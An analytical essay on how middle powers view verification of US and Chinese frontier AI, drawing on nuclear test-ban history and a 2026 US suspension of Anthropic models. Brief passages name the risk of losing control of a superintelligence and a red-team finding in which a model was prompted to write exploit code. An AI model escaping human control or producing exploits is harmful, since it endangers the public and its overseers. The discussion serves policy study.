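# What middle powers believe about AI, and whether they want American and Chinese AI programmes verified

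## Why a state outside the AI race might want to inspect it

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of the world's frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. Businesses and public services in other countries run on these models, and those countries would share in any disaster the models caused. Some of their governments want outsiders to check the American and Chinese programmes, roughly as inspectors check nuclear sites. Others would rather put their diplomatic effort into getting chips and models, and some see no need for inspection.

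### Middle powers and what they lack

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI define the term in different ways. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, uses it as shorthand for the G20 group of large economies without the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over such developers through its market, regional influence or regulation. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions studied. France and Canada are borderline cases. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train general-purpose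 models, but outside estimates put the computation they use below 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in Californian law.

Under both definitions, a middle power has significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI.

The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is the easiest to count. *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, put the two leaders' combined share at 90 per cent rather than 82. An older split of 75 per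 cent American and 15 per cent Chinese, from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, still circulates.

Counting compute by location also overstates how much of it the rest of the world controls. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt adds to Germany's share by location but not by ownership, and its owner is subject to the US government's authority.

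Model releases follow the same pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, credits the United States with 50 notable models released in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. These counts are rough because the list is hand-picked, models can qualify by being highly cited, and a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

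### Verification in five steps

Verification means gathering evidence, using methods the checked party does not control, on whether a state or company keeps to a declared limit or rule. For example, a treaty might forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, or instead set a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability that triggers a duty such as a report or a meeting of states. Under a computation limit, each party would declare its data centres, chips and large training runs. Inspectors or intelligence services would collect evidence to check the declaration, and somebody would have to judge whether any mismatch was a clerical error or a breach. The other parties could then respond with anything from a polite question to sanctions to restarting their own development.

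A state's ability to respond to a breach also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on a possible American and Chinese pause, argues that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A middle power that learns of a breach can complain, close its market or pressure an ally, but it has no paused frontier programme to restart, so it may still depend on Washington or Beijing to act.

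Most proposals gather their evidence from hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains that developers can copy data and algorithms in seconds, whereas chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

Chip records are the only source that an outsider can use without anyone's permission. Epoch AI found that China's customs figures for 2024–25 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is also imprecise, ranging from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

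Inspectors inside a data centre can do better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the owner keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check parts of it, for example by re-running some of the work in a facility both sides trust. The owner then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. In an invented example, 10,000 chips running all year supply 87.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 80 million. If a forbidden run would take 20 million, the owner cannot have done it with the remaining 7.6 million. But three such sites would have 22.8 million unexplained hours between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. This is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data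 centres.

Model testing measures what a system can do, which is what people actually worry about. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Such a test doesn't show what else the developer has. Pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or an outside body examines a model before release, only partly solves this problem. Scher and Thiergart add that testers must be sure they have the right model, and that the science of evaluation is still young.

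Finally, states can gather intelligence from spies, satellites, interviews and employees who talk. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, and neither needs new technology. Most of the other methods in their survey need years of research first. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates for building verification hardware into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for technology, since a person can walk into a data centre and count the chips. Whether a state will let that person in is a political decision that depends on what the state wants from the verification regime.

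### Safety, dominance, access, or no interest at all

A government with a *safety motive* wants verification to lower the risk that AI causes catastrophe or escapes human control, whoever builds it. The worry centres on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks and is not known to exist today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists losing control of a superintelligence among the dangers of a race.

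The same paper describes a different fear. A state that reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all the others, and international relations would move "from anarchy to hierarchy". A government with a *dominance motive* wants verification to limit the power of the leading AI states. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats both dangers as serious and concludes that middle powers are in a bleak position, since they can neither win the race nor stop it alone. Their remaining option is to side with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war on the way. It then has to keep respecting its ally's independence, even though nothing would compel it to.

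People often voice fears of runaway AI and of American dominance together, but the two can lead governments to want different things. Scher and Thiergart remark that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if tight export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, because Washington could then control frontier development through domestic regulation. A government that fears only runaway AI could accept that if it trusted the regulators, but one that fears American dominance would want to prevent it.

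A state with an *access motive* wants a place in the verification regime to secure models, chips or expertise. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and users in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can revoke within days. A seat in a verification body might make that access harder to revoke. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, suggests in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that middle powers would gain leverage and a more legitimate claim to take part in verification if they pooled their computing budgets. States can also get access without joining a verification body. Chatham House, the London think tank, points to the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital,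 energy and geopolitical position to bargain for advanced American models.

Measures that make inspection easier can even reduce middle powers' access to AI. Scher and Thiergart note that verification gets easier when few governments hold the chips, and they name export controls as one way to keep the number small. Many middle powers want sovereign AI, meaning models, chips or data centres that they can use without another state's permission. For them, a world with so few chip holders would look much like the dependence they are trying to escape.

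A government may also see AI as an ordinary economic technology and want no verification at all. Leicht contrasts a race for AI as a weapon with a race for AI as something like oil. In the oil version, a middle power needs revenue to buy chips and model access, and there is little to inspect. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), claims that most middle powers are uninterested in governing AI and put innovation first, citing Japan's innovation-focused law and India's light-touch approach. The commentary predates the June withdrawal and may be out of date, but it is still a reason not to assume that every state outside the race wants a say in it.

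### A worked example

A small calculation shows how differently these motives behave. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a government values a verified limit on frontier AI like this:

Value = (cut in risk of losing control × loss if that happens) + (cut in risk of domination × loss if that happens) − cost

State A thinks the limit would cut the chance of losing control of AI by six percentage points, and it rates the harm of losing control at 100. The limit would also cut the chance of domination by ten points, but State A rates that harm at only 10 because it is on good terms with the leaders. It rates the harm from inspections, delays and annoyed partners at 3. The limit's net benefit to State A is 0.06×100 + 0.10×10 − 3 = 4.

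State B is a tenth as worried about losing control but much more worried about being ruled from abroad, which gives 0.006×100 + 0.10×60 − 3 = 3.6. State C sees no risk of losing control and little harm in being ruled from abroad, which gives 0 + 0.10×10 − 3 = −2.

A and B have almost equal scores, so at a conference they would vote the same way and could make the same arguments. But if only Washington and Beijing inspect each other, and the risk of domination does not change, A still gains (3) while B loses (−2.4). In the last row of the table, everybody can inspect again, but the likely winner of the race is an ally, so each state counts the loss from domination at a quarter of its former size.

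| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members can inspect | 4 | 3.6 | −2 |
| Only Washington and Beijing inspect | 3 | −2.4 | −3 |
| All can inspect, and an ally leads | 3.25 | −0.9 | −2.75 |

The formula is crude because it treats the two dangers as separate and assumes that governments hold probabilities of this kind, which they mostly don't. Still, the points where A, B and C differ suggest four questions to ask a real state.

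A state outside the race might have to decide whether to accept a bilateral regime that it cannot see into. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states and are at first the only members of the governing council. State A can accept that if it believes what the two tell it. State B bears its share of the cost, gets almost nothing in return and comes out at −2.4. It might do worse if the two inspectors used the arrangement to divide the field between them. If the regime cost outsiders nothing, B would come out at 0.6 and would probably not object.

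Whether a state would open its own AI programme to inspection helps show what it fears. To a government that fears runaway AI, a laboratory at home is as dangerous as one abroad. A government that fears foreign domination has a strong reason to exempt its own developers, because they help protect it from that domination. Willingness to be inspected also shows how much a state cares. In the example, A would bear a cost of up to 7, and C no more than 1. This test is only informative for states with a serious developer, since any other state can promise full inspection without giving anything up.

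When an ally leads the AI race, State A's support for verification barely changes, while State B's turns negative. Forethought, a research organisation, advises liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China and to use Washington's need for them as leverage. A government that took this advice might still favour verification, but mostly of China.

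**Does it ask for shared benefits?** In the example, State C doesn't care about the regime's purpose but would join in return for models or chips worth more than 2. A request for benefits is weak evidence that a state is like C, since A and B would accept them too. Better evidence is whether the state still supports the regime when the benefits are removed from the text, and whether it cares how good the inspections are once it has received the benefits.

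### What counts as evidence of a motive

Governments do not publish their estimates, and a country's defence ministry may fear domination while its economics ministry wants chips. The questions therefore have to be answered from three kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in quality.

The most plentiful evidence of a state's motives is its public framing, in speeches, communiqués, votes and support for appeals such as the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models. Such framing takes little sacrifice, and speakers fit it to their audience. American allies can cite safety more easily than fear of Washington, particularly when American officials are present, so their framing probably overstates the safety motive. Knowing what governments privately believe would settle the matter, but outsiders learn this only through leaks, memoirs and archives, and the archives on AI will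 stay closed for decades. The remaining evidence is action that requires a state to give something up or take a risk, such as passing binding law, spending money, employing inspectors, opening a domestic company to examination or endangering a good relationship.

The record on this last measure is thin so far. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on their findings.

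This does not prove that middle powers are insincere about AI risk, because a state that can neither license nor tax a foreign developer has little to gain from passing a law against it. Whether a state makes sacrifices to reduce AI risk is better evidence of its beliefs if it had a real choice, which usually means that it has a large market, a developer of its own or something that Washington or Beijing needs.

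## The nuclear precedent: states without the bomb offer to verify a test ban, 1962–1996

For more than thirty years, governments without nuclear weapons sought a role in checking the governments that had them. They focused on a nuclear test ban because verifying one was a technical problem that some of them could help solve.

Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the air from a great distance. An underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the site of any tremor that might have been a test. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often maintained that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying. The United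 States, the Soviet Union and Britain had paused testing in 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed at the start of September 1961, and President Kennedy ordered new American tests on 5 September.

### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

A new disarmament conference opened in Geneva in March 1962, with members from the two military blocs and eight non-aligned states: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The three nuclear powers reserved test-ban negotiations for a subcommittee of their own. On 16 April the eight non-aligned states submitted a joint memorandum with a plan for verifying a test ban. The Soviet and American co-chairmen reprinted it in full in *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (Zorin and Dean, 1962).

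The eight proposed to base a monitoring system on observation posts that countries already ran, with new posts where necessary. An international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries", would process the data and report any explosion or suspicious event. Every party would have to give the commission the facts it needed, and could invite its scientists to visit. If the scientists still couldn't tell what had happened, they would discuss further steps, including a site visit, with the government concerned. They would then send their assessment to all the parties, and each party would decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

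The eight pledged no stations or money. What they could contribute was scientists whom neither bloc controlled.

The plan was unclear on the most important point, whether a government under suspicion had to let the scientists in. The government "could invite" the commission, but it also had to give "speedy and full co-operation". Moscow decided that entry was optional, and within three days offered to treat the memorandum as a basis for negotiation. Washington and London accepted it as "one of the bases", and the Americans rejected the Soviet reading.

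American diplomats were more calculating in private. The U.S. State Department's confidential *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* of May 1962 advised that any new American move should be "at least superficially" related to the eight-nation proposals. For four weeks the diplomats had asked detailed questions about the memorandum while conceding nothing. They also reported that the East–West quarrel over its meaning had deterred the sponsors from giving a definitive interpretation. According to a record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, an American negotiator told the subcommittee that the sponsors had said they were offering new thoughts and not a complete blueprint. Both sides could accept the memorandum because it was vague, but its vagueness also kept it from settling anything.

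The plan didn't delay any tests either. Kennedy approved a new series of atmospheric explosions two days after the eight states submitted it, and the explosions began on 25 April.

### Three inspections or seven

By the end of 1962, the American and Soviet disagreement had narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year. Kennedy (1963) wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Washington had wanted between twelve and twenty, and that his negotiator Arthur Dean had come down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev believed that Dean had offered two to four. The conversations behind this misunderstanding took place without an interpreter. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary in general, and that he would accept two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement. American and Soviet negotiators met ten times that month without agreeing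 on a number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

Washington then lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

A hypothetical example shows why a difference of four visits mattered. Suppose that instruments record fifty unidentified tremors in a year, that five are secret tests and the rest are earthquakes, and that inspectors choose sites at random. They would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and a 55 per cent chance with seven. If there were only one secret test, the chances would fall to 6 and 14 per cent. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better.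 Even so, no quota that Moscow would accept could give Washington anything near certainty.

Both sides looked for a number in between. In April, the American and British ambassadors offered Khrushchev a total of about thirty inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 10 June, Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic suggested three or four a year, or an equivalent number spread over several years. In their memorandum, which appears in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du Comité des dix-huit puissances sur le désarmement* (1963), the three countries acknowledged that science might one day make inspections unnecessary, but they thought that for the time being a few visits would help to dispel mutual distrust.

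If the press report was right, the two sides now differed by little more than one visit a year. But in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would permit no inspections. This suggests that Moscow objected to having any foreign inspectors on its soil, and a compromise figure from neutral states could not overcome that objection.

On 5 August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests with its own instruments. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which called for inspection. A week later the three powers praised the Geneva conference's contribution, but the treaty gave the conference's non-aligned members no part in verification.

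### Sweden works on the detection problem

Sweden kept working on the scientific side of the dispute. In 1966 its Foreign Ministry invited scientists to discuss a "detection club" that would exchange seismic data. The newspaper report *Swedish Disarmament Bid* listed Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy as participants, and Moscow approved of Poland's attendance. The Wilson Center's *Extract from Decisions of the Politburo of the CPSU CC* (1966), a translation from the party archives, gives the Soviet leadership's conditions. Members were to take on no duty to accept inspections and to share data only out of goodwill, and each state, rather than an international body, was to judge what the data meant.

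The technical capacity to verify a test ban grew over the next decade. Sweden opened a seismic station at Hagfors in 1969. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that year estimated that 50 to 100 high-quality stations could monitor underground explosions effectively. Experts from Canada, Japan and Sweden began meeting in 1972.

In spring 1976 Sweden formally proposed a standing group of experts, and on 22 July the Geneva conference created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. Ola Dahlman of Sweden was chairman when the group reported on its thirty-second session (Conference on Disarmament 1991). Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, was its scientific secretary throughout its twenty years. Sweden also offered to host an international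 data centre, with support from the Netherlands.

The experts designed a system for exchanging data and ran international technical tests of it, starting in 1984. National institutes in many countries did most of the work, and only a small part took place at the sessions in Geneva. The group had long mandates and chose its own leaders, so it could continue through years when nobody was negotiating a ban. Both superpowers tolerated the work, probably because it committed them to nothing. In August 1986 Moscow, which twenty years earlier had insisted on goodwill alone, proposed that countries exchange Level II data, the detailed recordings of a tremor.

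### Six governments offer to watch a testing halt

The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania issued a joint appeal for nuclear disarmament on 22 May 1984. In October 1985 they wrote to President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to ask for a twelve-month halt to testing. They were ready to help arrange verification through third parties if that was the obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Alfonsín, de la Madrid and the other four leaders wrote that such verification would give a high degree of certainty that testing had stopped, and that they intended to set up the means for it on their own territory.

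Sweden already had working equipment for detecting nuclear tests. Its National Defence Research Institute counted twelve American explosions, eight French and one British in 1986, according to *Twenty-one nuclear tests in 1986* (1987), a Reuter report in The Press. The institute could collect this data without anyone's permission. The government also set aside two million crowns to investigate a satellite for checking disarmament agreements.

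In August 1986 the six met at Ixtapa in Mexico and issued a separate document on verification measures, which four of them sent to the Conference on Disarmament. Eleven days after the meeting, Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to testing for the third time. The six can take little credit for the halt, since he had begun it in July 1985, before their letter, and their appeal for both sides to stop suited the Soviet government, which had already done so. In their *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno* to Reagan, the six publicly thanked him for the detailed and concrete ideas in his reply on testing. But American tests continued, and neither superpower gave the six a monitoring role.

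### The 1996 network and the inspectors who visit other people

In 1996 states concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and adopted a monitoring network whose seismic part the Group of Scientific Experts had designed and tested. The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, the lower end of the 1969 estimate, and 120 auxiliary ones. Three other networks, modelled on the seismic one, detect sound waves in the oceans and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna processes the data and shares it with all member states.

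The Politburo's conditions of 1966 partly survived in the 1996 treaty. Sharing data is now a duty, but the data centre leaves the final judgment on any event to each government, as Moscow had wanted. The eight states had wanted scientists to issue an assessment when they made their proposal in 1962. On-site inspections need the votes of 30 of the executive council's 51 members, and can happen only after the treaty enters into force. It hasn't done so because 44 listed states must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, have not. The monitoring network is running anyway, and recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

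By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and requires every other member to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five have no such duty, although each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. People who now call for an AI counterpart to the IAEA are therefore citing an agency whose compulsory inspections apply to states without nuclear weapons.

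Throughout the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Sweden doubted that the nuclear powers would ever disarm. Bergenäs records that Sweden joined West Germany and Italy in insisting on a right to leave the treaty at three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a member's supreme interests. That right became Article X of the treaty.

### What the states without the bomb wanted

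The joint appeals mostly express a safety motive. The eight states wrote in 1962 that they wished to "save humanity from the evil of further nuclear tests". At Ixtapa the six leaders, in their *Declaración de México*, invoked Hiroshima and described the world as living on borrowed time. Ethiopia, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic wrote of the suffering that radiation would bring to later generations. They also hoped that a ban would release money and scientific knowledge for peaceful projects, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. That hope is closer to an access motive.

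Such statements were easy to make, and states with different aims could make the same ones. India signed both the 1962 memorandum and the 1985 letter, yet it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own bomb. Most supporters of a test ban also had little to give up. Under the 1962 plan they would have had to hand over the same information as the superpowers, but a state that was not testing had no tests to hide.

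Sweden's conduct is better evidence. It gave up its own nuclear weapons programme, then paid for a seismic station and two decades of expert work. But its motives were mixed. The station belonged to a defence institute, and a neutral country close to the Soviet Union had military reasons to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. Resentment of unequal treatment shows more clearly in the bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the non-nuclear states were the ones to be inspected.

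### How far the comparison with AI goes

Sweden's experience suggests that a middle power with expertise can help shape verification without having nuclear weapons. Its scientists were useful to both sides, and they had built their methods before the politicians wanted a treaty. A country that became unusually good at testing models or auditing chip records might play a similar role.

States without the bomb can also help by hosting monitoring equipment. In his letter to Khrushchev, Kennedy suggested putting some unmanned seismic stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan so that fewer would be needed on Soviet soil. Daley similarly argues that a real AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from the other states that host the relevant chips, cloud services and training capacity.

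The dispute over spying also applies to AI verification. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access one state needs to check another can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. For AI, the secrets at risk include how a laboratory trains its models.

Outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a forbidden AI training run. A station in Sweden can record the shock from an explosion in another country without that country's permission. Computation produces no such signal. Outsiders can see a data centre from a distance, but they need its owner's cooperation to learn whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Underground tests are the nearest parallel, since outsiders could often tell that something had happened without knowing what. But an explosion is a single event, while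 a data centre runs day and night for mostly legitimate reasons.

Seismologists could practise on a steady supply of earthquakes and on the superpowers' own tests. People who want to verify AI training need a data centre whose owner will let them in, though middle powers could let them practise in the ones they control. Verifiers will probably also have less time. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years on verifying nuclear testing, which changed slowly, whereas AI developers release stronger models every few months.

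The leading AI states may also have less incentive to accept verification than the nuclear powers did. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting rough parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have little reason to let others monitor it. In 1963, with less at stake, the nuclear powers banned only the tests they could monitor on their own. An AI agreement limited in the same way would cover very little, because neither Washington nor Beijing can see much of the other's training from outside.

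## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from the newest models of one of its leading AI developers. Governments today rely on American AI, whereas those that offered to verify a nuclear test ban did not need American or Soviet bombs to run their banks and hospitals. Several analysts concluded that middle powers should worry less about what happens inside American laboratories than about losing access to their products.

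### From Project Glasswing to the Commerce Department's letter

In April 2026 the San Francisco AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through this scheme, called Project Glasswing, the company wanted defenders to repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

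Anthropic did not name the countries. The Financial Times listed fourteen, including Australia, France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which takes the list from TechCrunch. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

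On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

The American order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic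 had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the foreign organisations that joined on 2 June may have kept the older Mythos Preview, although later accounts often say that foreigners lost "Mythos".

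The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026), which meant that one department could cut off foreign access to a commercial product in an afternoon.

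The reason emerged later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Foreign governments had little basis for judging whether the order was justified, because Lutnick had given no reasons and Washington had presented its evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

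### How access came back

Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use the model. Anthropic described the organisations as American. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as did Mythos 5 for everyone else.

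On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its newest family of models, to only a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had requested the limit and that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them". The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. For four days, the newest models from both companies were available only to organisations whose names the US government knew.

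Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The company was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. The government later dropped the limit on GPT-5.6 too.

Anthropic also announced new commitments to the US government. It would give officials early access to important models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff during testing, and set aside compute for government research. The episode therefore ended with more outside checking of a frontier developer, all of it by the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the US government decided by letter whether people in Britain could use the model.

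### What Brussels asked for

On Sunday 14 June, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the shutdown showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. A day later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models and faster measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

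By 25 June Virkkunen had raised the ban with the Trump administration and spoken to Anthropic. She told Bloomberg that Europe needed advanced models to find weaknesses in its technology supply chains, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026). In late June the EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

In these remarks the Commission wanted equal treatment now and independence later. It did not ask to examine Fable 5 or the evidence against it, although "cooperation" on powerful models could be read broadly to include joint testing. Its motive was mostly access, with some resentment of American power. The remarks are fairly good evidence of what bothered the Commission about the suspension, because it made them within days of the loss of access. They are weaker evidence of how Europe ranks its fears in general,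 since people complaining about a blocked product will talk about that product.

European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, which it could tie to investment in data centres and back with credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that the French developer Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked both large data centres and the electricity for them.

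### Carnegie's four worlds

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two co-authors from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), treats this disagreement as a question about the future. It argues that the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four scenarios.

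In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group develops systems that others cannot copy. The leading laboratories protect their methods and prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs). American export controls preserve the lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration its best models, as it briefly did in June. Allied governments may get some access while the public gets much less. The advice for this world is to hold a position in the AI supply chain, or some other point of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut a country off.

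The other three worlds are called "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", and the two variables suggest how they would differ. If the premium is small, a cut-off like the one in June does little harm, because a cheap model works nearly as well. A country then gains most by putting AI to use quickly, and it has less time to do so if progress is fast. If the premium is large but progress is slow, Washington can still ration the best systems, but its allies have years to bargain for better terms or build an alternative. Winter-Levy thinks that leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost all of these worlds, and he recommends keeping options open where the right choice is unclear.

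The June episode shows that the premium depends on the task. A company using Fable 5 for routine programming could switch to an older Claude model and lose some quality. A team defending an electricity grid had no real substitute for Mythos 5, if Anthropic is right that no other model found and exploited vulnerabilities as effectively. The premium can also be brief. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. A country might be in Chokepoint World for cybersecurity and, for nearly everything else, in one of the worlds where losing access matters less, and its position might change within a year.

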